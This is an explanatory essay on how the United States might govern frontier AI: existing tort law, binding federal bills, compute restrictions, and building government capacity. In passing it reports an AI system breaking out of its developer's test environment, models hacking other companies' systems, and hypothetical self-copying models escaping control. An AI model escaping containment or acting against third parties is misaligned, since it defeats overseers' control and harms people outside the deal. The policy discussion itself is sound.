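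The internet example is weaker evidence for relying on existing law because internet companies grew up with an exemption from part of it. An AI developer that had to answer in court for everything its model wrote would face stricter rules than they did. The American companies also had rich investors and a huge home market, so it is hard to know how much of their success came from the policy. Still, the example shows that an important technology can flourish when a government holds back from regulating it.

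### How general law handles a new tool

Dickinson's article explains how courts could manage without a special law for AI, mostly by using the common law, which judges build up case by case. The common law defines people's duties to each other without mentioning the tools they use. Stealing someone's property is wrong whether the thief has a sword or a 3D-printed gun. The rules can also extend to new kinds of property. In 2007, New York's highest court let a plaintiff use the old claim of conversion, which covers the wrongful taking of belongings, for digital property. Dickinson also cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who thinks that even Roman contract law would serve modern business with minor updates.

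Some general law comes from statutes, and Dickinson does not object to these. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, so it covers a website that shows a fake countdown to hurry customers, even though nobody in 1914 could have had websites in mind.

Lawyers call broad terms like these standards, as opposed to rules. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write because the lawmaker has to settle the details in advance. A standard leaves the details for a court to settle later, which makes it harder to apply and leaves people unsure what the law requires until the court decides. Montana tried a reasonableness standard for speeding between 1995 and 1998, but Dickinson admits that most drivers would rather have a number on a sign. He argues for standards because a number goes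 out of date when the facts change, and with AI they change often.

Defamation law can apply to what an AI model writes, even though the model has no reputation for honesty to lose and no intention to harm anyone. Under modern American law, a victim usually has to show that the defendant communicated a false, damaging statement and was at least careless about whether it was true. The defendant need not have written the statement. In 1983, a Georgia court dealt with a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The phone company was open to a libel claim even though nobody had meant to insult the shop.

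Drawing on the law professor Eugene Volokh, Dickinson describes two ways in which an AI developer could be liable for defamation:

- The model's design was defective, meaning that a better design was available and would have avoided the false statement.
- The company learned about the false statement, could have corrected it, and went on publishing it.

People have already objected to false claims about them in AI output. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT had described him as having gone to prison for bribery. In 2025 the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its Llama model had falsely placed him at the January 6 riot in Washington and that the company had refused to correct the error.

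The second test suits a web page better than a language model. A publisher can delete a page, but a model generates each answer anew and may repeat the accusation in different words after the company has blocked the first version. A court would have to decide how much effort at correction is enough, but judges and juries make similar decisions about care in many kinds of cases, so this seems like a good example of old law adapting.

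### Accidents that nobody can explain

Physical injuries are harder. Normally a manufacturer pays for defects in its product and a user pays for using it carelessly. But suppose a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another car. The fault could lie in the code, the training data or some unforeseeable interaction between systems, and even the engineers may be unable to say which. Dickinson admits that the usual law is hard to apply here, and describes several ways for courts to respond.

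| Approach | What the victim has to prove | Who bears the loss if nobody can explain the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Someone's carelessness caused the crash | The victim or the victim's insurer |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") | Crashes like this normally happen only when someone in the defendant's position is careless | The defendant, unless it can show that it took enough care |
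| Strict liability | The AI system caused the injury | The manufacturer |
| Comparison with other drivers | The system does at least as much harm as the average driver, human or AI | It depends on the system's safety record |

*Res ipsa loquitur* dates from a nineteenth-century English case in which a barrel fell on a man walking past a flour dealer's shop. He couldn't show what had gone wrong, but barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Courts now apply the same reasoning when surgeons leave objects inside patients. It also helped drivers who sued Toyota after their cars suddenly accelerated. In 2013 a federal judge let their litigation go ahead even though their expert couldn't identify the precise software fault.

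Under the last approach in the table, from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, an AI system would be reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. For example, human drivers might injure 2 people per million miles and AI drivers an average of 1, with the weights proportional to the miles driven.

| | AI drives 10% of miles | AI drives 90% of miles |
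|---|---|---|
| Average injuries per million miles | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 |
| A system that injures 1.5 | Reasonable | Negligent |

The standard becomes stricter as safer systems replace less safe ones, without anyone amending a statute. This is a neat answer to the pacing problem for common accidents. But it relies on averaging many accidents, so it would be little use for judging a system whose main danger was one enormous accident.

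Dickinson argues that courts have long experience with most components of these approaches, but he doesn't choose between them. The choice matters a great deal to a developer, which might owe nothing under ordinary negligence and millions under strict liability. Courts in different states could choose differently, and a case that settles before judgment sets no precedent. Elected legislators have at least as good a claim as judges to decide who should bear such losses. A short, general statute could make the choice and leave courts to apply it.

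### Printing presses, elevators and hackers

If general law is adequate, a special law for AI is unnecessary, and Dickinson thinks such laws often do damage. In his view, people greet a new technology with wonder, then become frightened and demand legislation.

The Catholic Church at first called printing a "divine art". After printed copies of Martin Luther's protest spread across Europe from 1517, the Church tightened its control over publishing and listed the books that Catholics could not read. England's rulers also welcomed the press and then turned against it. They required printers to get licences, and the Star Chamber, a royal court, could have offenders mutilated.

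People had better reasons to fear elevators, since early ones often killed passengers when a rope broke. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a platform high above a New York crowd and had an assistant cut the rope. His new safety brake caught the platform within inches. A department store installed a passenger elevator in 1857 but removed it because customers wouldn't use it. When accidents reached the courts, judges mostly applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures then added rules. Many states barred people under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. New York banned women from operating one before 7 a.m., and some of the women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men. Minnesota required operators to be licensed, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

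These stories show how a safety law can serve other interests, but they don't show that special laws usually fail. The sixteenth-century censors were protecting their own power, so they are a poor guide to rules about dangerous products. Some of the elevator laws required safety clutches and automatic doors, which sound sensible, and Dickinson gives no accident figures to show whether they saved lives. General law also had gaps, as Ogburn's example of the injured factory workers shows. In 1895 a Wisconsin court threw out an injury claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with the manufacturer.

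Dickinson has stronger evidence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into government and financial computers. The Act made it a crime to access such a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer that affects interstate commerce, which came to mean nearly any device connected to the internet. Employers could also sue under it.

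By then many people used computers at work, under rules set by their employers. If breaking those rules counted as exceeding authorised access, checking personal email at the office might be a federal crime. Courts disagreed about this reading until the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2021, in a case about a policeman who had looked up a number plate for private reasons. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the Act covers people who obtain information they have no right to see, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. They observed that the government's reading could have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

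The story supports Dickinson's warning that a statute can remain in force after the conditions it was written for have changed, but it gives less support to his preference for broad language and patient courts. Prosecutors could stretch "authorized access" so far because the phrase is vague, and courts took 25 years after the 1996 amendment to agree on what it meant. A narrower definition of hacking might have aged better.

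### When a lawsuit comes too late

Courts normally act after somebody has suffered harm, but existing law can still help prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them. That incentive is only as large as the amount the company expects to pay.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The developer could remove the danger by spending $500 million on safety.

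| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Expected damage to society (1% of $1 trillion) | $10 billion |
| Most the developer can pay | $10 billion |
| Developer's expected payment (1% of $10 billion) | $100 million |
| Cost of the safety work | $500 million |

The safety work would prevent expected damage worth twenty times its cost, but it would cost the developer five times as much as the lawsuits it would avoid. If victims could prove the cause of the damage only half the time, the developer's expected payment would fall to $50 million. A developer might still do the work out of conscience or concern for its reputation, but the threat of being sued wouldn't be enough to persuade it.

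Insurance only partly solves this problem. A developer's insurer would have good reason to inspect its models, but insurers can run out of money too, and only a legislature could make every developer buy a policy. Dickinson suggests that people insure themselves against unexplained AI accidents, as they already do against car crashes. That would pay the victims but give the developer no extra reason to be careful.

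Lawsuits also fail when there is nobody to sue, as with an AI agent whose owner has disappeared. *Res ipsa loquitur* can help a victim prove that a known defendant, such as Toyota, was careless, but it is of little use in finding a defendant.

The objection is strongest when the harm is catastrophic. Common law improves by trial and error, since judges learn from one case how to handle the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thierer quotes, argues that trial and error is no use against risks to humanity's survival, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Courts could still learn from a disaster that killed a million people, but the harm would be far too great to accept as a way of setting a precedent.

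Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with Thierer, and think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping dirtier fuels in use. But hardly anyone, they note, would let individuals buy as many nuclear bombs as they liked and leave the courts to deal with the consequences. If AI becomes as militarily important as nuclear fission, they argue, governments will have to regulate it to some extent. They suspect that people who want to leave AI to the market tacitly assume it will never become that powerful.

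The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a nuclear bomb has hardly any peaceful uses, while the same AI model might help a child with chemistry homework and help a terrorist make a chemical weapon. Winter and Bullock also concede that it would have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them. So the comparison shows that existing law would not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous technology, but not what the new law should say.

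Thierer had already accepted most of this in 2020. He wrote that nuclear and chemical weapons obviously justify restrictions in advance, and that Bostrom was right to ask whether future technologies might be similar. He opposed worldwide surveillance and censorship of dangerous knowledge because they would threaten freedom and beneficial research. But he saw merit in restricting access to dangerous materials, catching more of the people who misuse them, and assessing risks more carefully. He could also imagine treaties on autonomous weapons, modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. He called the worst scenarios for robots and AI far-fetched, but said they might still warrant some precaution.

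The dispute is therefore partly about whether advanced AI falls under Thierer's exception, and his test doesn't settle that. He says precaution is most justified when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". If any one of these is enough, many AI systems might qualify, including driverless cars. If a harm has to be highly probable as well as catastrophic, the exception would exclude the model with a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage.

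### What defenders reply

Dickinson and Frazier answer that AI is less unusual than it looks, and that courts have coped with other complicated and dangerous things, such as industrial machinery, medicines and aircraft. But in the United States, a company needs the government's approval before it can sell a new medicine or airliner, so the examples suggest that courts work well alongside a regulator.

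They also defend the slowness of courts, arguing that a slow process is better than a quick one that makes mistakes hard to undo. Courts hear new cases all year, while a bad statute stays in force until legislators change it. This argument is persuasive for small, frequent harms, such as defamation or minor crashes, where judges can learn from each earlier case.

Dickinson's more general reply draws on what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of comparing a flawed arrangement with an imaginary perfect one. Lawsuits have gaps, but regulators have limited staff, careers to think about and politicians to please. They may go after unpopular companies and spare the ones they hope to work for. Anyone proposing a new agency should compare it, with all its likely faults, to the courts as they are. This is a fair argument against giving officials wide discretion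 over ordinary products. It is a weaker answer to the danger of catastrophe, because a mediocre inspector might prevent some disasters that even an excellent court could only address afterwards.

For new, systemic risks, Dickinson and Frazier would accept "targeted, temporary statutes". Each would have a sunset clause, so that it expired unless legislators found evidence for renewing it, and a "sunrise" clause, which would delay it until, for example, the agency had enough experts to enforce it. Someone would also have to review whether the law had worked. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that Congress will write many such laws, because voters reward politicians for acting quickly and visibly.

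Thierer made these concessions as early as 2020, and Dickinson, writing in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation* in January 2026, still thought that changes to the law should be "rare, modest, and general". What Thierer wants from Congress has changed more. In 2020 he had little faith that legislatures would clean up their own rules, and looked to entrepreneurs to force them to. In May 2025 he and Frazier counted about 1,000 AI bills in state and federal legislatures in four months, and urged Congress to get serious about preemption. That means passing a federal law that overrides state ones, which may now be necessary if AI is to be left to existing law.

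Under the sunrise clause, a safety law can't take effect until an agency has the experts to enforce it. Somebody has to hire those experts before then, and Winter and Bullock expect that to take years.

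## The case for binding rules made by government

Supporters of binding rules want the law to require safety work before a disaster, because a court can make a company pay only afterward. They point out that a dangerous model could harm many people who never agreed to the risk. A company that slows down alone to protect those people loses business to one that doesn't. Some of the harm would be permanent, so learning from the mistake would not undo it. Only a government can bind every company at once while being accountable to the people at risk.

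These steps depend on one another. For example, if a dangerous model could hurt only its own users, they could switch to a safer one, and competition would reward caution.

### Harm to outsiders

An externality is a cost that a deal imposes on people who took no part in it. When a shop rents an AI agent, both the shop and the developer expect to gain. If the agent breaks into a hospital's computers while working for the shop, the hospital bears the damage, although it had no part in the deal. The developer has little reason to count that damage when it sets its safety budget, so it spends less on safety than it would if it owned the hospital.

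Politicians who want new rules say that such incidents have already begun. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin said in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's test environment. In November, Representative Sara Jacobs complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems".

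A company can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, but Greg Casar, the congressman who proposed the tax on tokens, objects to letting it decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry", he said, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He exaggerates, but he is right about medicines and airliners. Lawsuits can make a developer consider the hospital's losses as well as its own, but not losses larger than everything the developer owns.

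### Why two companies would both rush

Suppose companies A and B have each built a new model and must decide whether to test it for six months or rush it out. They are competing for $20 billion in profit, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one rushes, it gets $16 billion and the other gets $4 billion.

Each rushed model also creates a risk of an accident that would frighten customers away from both companies. The expected cost to each company is $5 billion per rushed model. Outsiders would lose much more, but neither company counts those losses.

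| Profit in billions of dollars | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −1, B: 11 |
| A rushes | A: 11, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B tests, A earns $11 billion by rushing and $10 billion by testing. If B rushes, A breaks even by rushing and loses $1 billion by testing. Each company therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both rush and earn nothing, although they could have earned $10 billion each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could promise each other to test, but each would still gain $1 billion by breaking its promise.

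Now suppose that the law requires the tests, and that a company that skips them always pays a fine of $3 billion.

| Profit in billions of dollars | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −1, B: 8 |
| A rushes | A: 8, B: −1 | A: −3, B: −3 |

With the fine, each company does better by testing, whatever the other does, so both test and neither pays the fine. Each gains $10 billion compared with having no law. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow if its competitor didn't have to.

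However, a fine deters rushing only if its amount multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company gains by rushing. If rushing gains a company $1 billion and inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed $4 billion.

Some proposed penalties look small by this standard. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier developers. A violation of its main duties could cost up to $1 million a day, or about $180 million over six months. A company in the example would pay that and rush anyway, unless it faced several violations at once. Defying an emergency order could cost ten times as much, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

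The result also depends on the numbers in the example. A company that rushes gains an extra $6 billion of business and bears $5 billion of the expected cost of an accident. If its share were $7 billion, it would test without any law, and public anger or strict liability might raise it that high. Companies that compete for years can also keep testing without a law if each continues only while the others do. That becomes harder as more companies join, because any of them can start the rush.

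ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies have endorsed a government ban on artificial superintelligence. One, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These employees don't speak for their companies, but their position makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone can want everyone to stop and still see little point in stopping alone.

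### What governments could lose by waiting

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether a government could still act if it waited for clear evidence of danger while companies raced to build advanced AI. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

Under the restraint he describes, governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, they would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made powerful models cheaper to train. Each country would let others verify that it was complying. People could keep using existing models.

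The plan targets training because training a model is much easier to detect than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.

Barnett then lists 15 developments that could defeat the plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do enormous harm itself, or if people could modify or use it to build one that could.

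| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training keeps needing less computing power; a new kind of AI makes the limits obsolete; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can run and copy itself without people gets loose |
| Difficult | Chips spread beyond governments' sight; chipmaking spreads to more countries; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; war or new AI powers put a US–China agreement out of reach |
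| Possible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections; countries are unwilling to punish violations |

A dangerous model is hard to get rid of because it is a file. The leading models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies across many chips during training. A company could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a foreign government that none remained.

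The computing power needed for training falls more gradually. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one a little over eight years from now at the slow rate, or about two years and three months from now at the fast rate. Barnett thinks limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

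Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do, so governments might pass the point of no return without noticing. Barnett concludes that they should act early, starting with measures he considers fairly cheap. He recommends that they track chips, for example with location devices that owners cannot switch off, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. They should also require developers to report their models' abilities and any incidents, fund research on how to monitor chips, and begin sharing information with rivals.

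Governments have good reason not to wait for certainty, because the measures are worth their cost even if governments will probably never need them, as long as the chance of needing them isn't tiny. But none of the measures would slow the progress in training methods that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. If the estimate of 60 is right, tracking chips would give governments only a few years, and they would have to decide about research within that time.

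### Binding everyone

An industry body can set standards for its members, but a company that dislikes the standards can leave. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders to let the government set compulsory safety standards and to require independent audits. They welcomed the companies' voluntary steps towards openness but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

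Senator Adam Schiff of California makes a similar case for putting independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says that only legislation can require this of every company. He cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. The example is a little awkward for his argument, because Congress had more than a decade to act on social media and, as he admits, is still failing to.

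Public authority also gives outsiders some say. The hospital in the earlier example isn't a customer of the AI developer, so it can't take its business elsewhere, but its patients and staff can vote. Their influence is weak because elections also involve many other issues, and a foreign hospital's patients have no vote at all. Still, those who can vote have more influence over the law than they would have over a company's private safety policy.

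### Four bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to turn this argument into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills with a similar structure. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. A fourth bill, from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence.

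| Bill | Who checks models | Who can block a model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, by refusing approval before release | Depends on setting up the new regulator |
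| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government, if a model is dangerous | Depends on the new regulator; the July version set a 180-day deadline for the main regulations |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would review developers' plans | The department, by refusing approval; the ban itself would block superintelligence | An immediate pause on the most advanced development until the department issues rules |

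(Independent verification organizations are private bodies, approved by government, that check a developer against safety requirements.)

Two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally, which matters because a model can escape or help build a more dangerous successor before any customer sees it. The draft also addresses the externality directly by making developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties.

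It is also the first bill to address the speed of AI development itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The draft's main weakness is the 18-month wait. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028. At the rates Barnett cites, the computing power needed to match a given model would by then have fallen at least fivefold, and perhaps more than 400-fold. The government needs some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. In the meantime, it would have to rely on emergency orders, which are a poor substitute for routine testing because an official has to notice the danger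 first.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the Trump administration's existing reviews of models before release. The FRONTIER Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

Under the July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk when its model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This definition at least counts harm to outsiders, but it can let a developer skip worthwhile safety work. The model in the earlier example had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If its expected benefits were $11 billion, the developer could pass the test without doing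 the $500 million of safety work that would have removed the danger. A better test would also require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost.

Sanders and Casar would go much further. According to ABC News, their bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to deceive humans. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. Read literally, though, the deception criterion could cover a poker program that bluffs, so a law with such long prison sentences needs a narrower test.

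Federal bills changed quickly in their treatment of state law during 2026. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July FRONTIER Act, aimed at laws such as California's and New York's, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports and openness about catastrophic risk. By December, none of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs described hers as "a floor – not a ceiling".

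Keeping state laws lets California close a gap while Congress debates. It may also let California set the rule for everyone, because a developer that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state. Voters in Ohio would then live under a standard they had no say in. That seems a smaller problem than having no adequate standard for a danger that could spread across the country.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four with formal backing from both parties, and just one of its sponsors is a Republican. ABC News reported in September that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

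### Rivals abroad

Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was leading China by a lot. If he is right, a rule that slows American developers could let a country without such a rule win. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to pause too.

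They are applying the prisoner's dilemma to countries. The United States and China might each prefer that both go carefully, but a country that slows down alone falls behind, and there is no world government to impose the fine. Barnett accepts this and thinks lasting restraint would require an international agreement, with inspections good enough for each side to trust.

Barnett's precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Copies of a file are harder to count than missiles, so inspectors could not reliably confirm that a country had deleted a dangerous model. Training is easier to check because most AI chips sit in a small number of large data centres, which inspectors could visit and also monitor through satellite images and records of power supplies. An agreement would therefore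 have to be in place before anyone trained the model it was meant to prevent. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept such inspections, but thinks they might if they saw no other way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

The risk of falling behind also depends on the rule. A pause of unknown length could eliminate America's lead, while a few weeks of testing before each release would reduce it much less. A duty to protect models from theft could help preserve the lead, since a rival that steals a model doesn't have to build it. The July FRONTIER Act required large developers to plan for this kind of theft. Houchin, who supported that bill, argued that the country needs both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries.

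Supporters of a ban add that winning the race is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. Sanders said it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their own leaders admit they are losing control. His bill would tell the new department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, while imposing the pause at home. A pause at home makes sense if the main danger is an accident in an American laboratory, but it could make matters worse if the main danger is a hostile country building superintelligence first.

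### Rules that protect large firms

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from competition. The July FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid this by giving bigger developers more duties. Anyone who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a published safety plan and an annual audit. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a verification organization.

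This would spare a start-up most of the cost, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. According to its summary, the bill would let an official raise these thresholds. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, as Barnett expects, the thresholds would need to fall, which would take another act of Congress.

Some safety measures would favour large firms however carefully Congress drafted them. Barnett wants governments to discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from big data centres. That would make the chips easier to track, but it would also enrich the data centres' owners. The largest developers don't always want the strictest law, though. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

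### Abuse of the power to halt a model

A president who can stop a model for safety reasons could also stop one because its developer had criticised him. The July FRONTIER Act included protections against this. The Commerce Secretary could issue a final order only after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as helping to cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

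A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and could last 45 days. Because rivals release new models every few months, an order of that length could seriously harm a developer, even one that later wins in court. A shorter first order would limit the harm but give officials less time to investigate a real emergency.

Licensing is easier to abuse than emergency orders. Officials have to act openly and give reasons to misuse an emergency order, but under a licensing law they can punish a company just by delaying a decision on its application. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would therefore need a deadline for decisions and a quick route to court when officials missed it.

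The danger of abuse exists even without a new law, because the administration already reviews models before release. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Such a statute would protect companies better than an informal arrangement whose rules the president can change.

### Whether officials know enough

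Legal powers are of little use to a government that cannot tell which models are dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requiring checks before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach of putting government evaluators inside the companies.

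The July FRONTIER Act paid much less attention to staffing. It relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write regulations within 180 days and license the verification organizations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's office. An official without a staff is unlikely to write good regulations by that deadline.

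The June draft did more about funding. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A developer in the top tier of the July bill would spend at least 33 times that amount on AI each year. Inspectors don't need to match that spending, but they have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies they inspect. Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits the spending.

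## The case for preparing government now and regulating later

Any law on frontier AI needs officials who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and governments have few of them. Winter and Bullock propose that governments hire those officials first and write most of the rules later. They call this radical optionality and think it would reduce risk with almost no effect on innovation, because taxpayers would bear nearly all of the cost.

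### Four assumptions

Their argument, published in April 2026, starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how society could best gain the benefits and limit the risks.
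3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption, and admit that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled. The fourth matters most to their case for acting now, because an agency that could recruit experts and set up secure laboratories in a month could safely wait for the danger to appear.

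Someone could accept all four and still want strict rules immediately. Winter and Bullock therefore need a separate argument against regulating early.

### Against regulating on a guess

The strict precautionary principle would block transformative AI until its developers proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm regulation can do. They object less to the European Union's milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

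Some scholars defend precaution by saying that human extinction would be infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its potential benefit is infinite too. They add that authoritarian states would probably continue the research if democracies stopped. The first reply defeats the argument from infinity but doesn't show that the benefits are as likely as the risks. Winter and Bullock rely instead on what they admit is a rough rule, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

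They also reject anticipatory governance, in which regulators predict where a technology is going and write rules in advance. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 law on home taping that personal computers soon overtook. Such mistakes can last because Congress rarely revisits laws it has passed. In 2023, it passed only 27 bills that became law.

One failed law about home taping is weak evidence that governments can't predict technology. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that radical optionality also relies on predictions, but these are much broader. A government can be fairly sure it will need people who understand AI, even if it doesn't know which products they will have to regulate.

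The last argument is political. Proponents said people who want a ban or a licensing system should support radical optionality anyway, because stricter proposals had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Several stricter bills reached Congress later in 2026, but none is close to passing, so this is still good advice for anyone who wants results quickly.

### What governments would do now

| Area | What Winter and Bullock recommend |
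|---|---|
| Reporting and openness | Developers send sensitive information to a federal agency and publish the rest. Independent audits come next. |
| Whistleblowers | Employees can safely report a serious danger to a federal office, even if nobody has broken a law. |
| Information sharing | Companies can share safety findings without breaching antitrust law. Agencies and allied governments exchange test results. |
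| Flexible rules | Some duties apply only if a stated condition occurs, and agencies can update definitions. |
| Testing | Congress gives CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money. Governments also subsidise independent testers. |
| Security | The government writes voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and could require them of companies that want federal contracts or grants. |
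| Hiring | Agencies pay more and recruit faster. A reserve of private experts stands ready for emergencies. |
| State laws | Congress leaves them alone until it has decided on a federal approach. |

Most of these would require very little of developers. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

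The whistleblower proposal would close a gap in current law. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and without breaking any law, so an employee who reported the plan might have had no protection.

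Winter and Bullock think hiring is the most important item. Private employers can pay AI experts many times a government salary. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and they think even Britain's funding is far too little.

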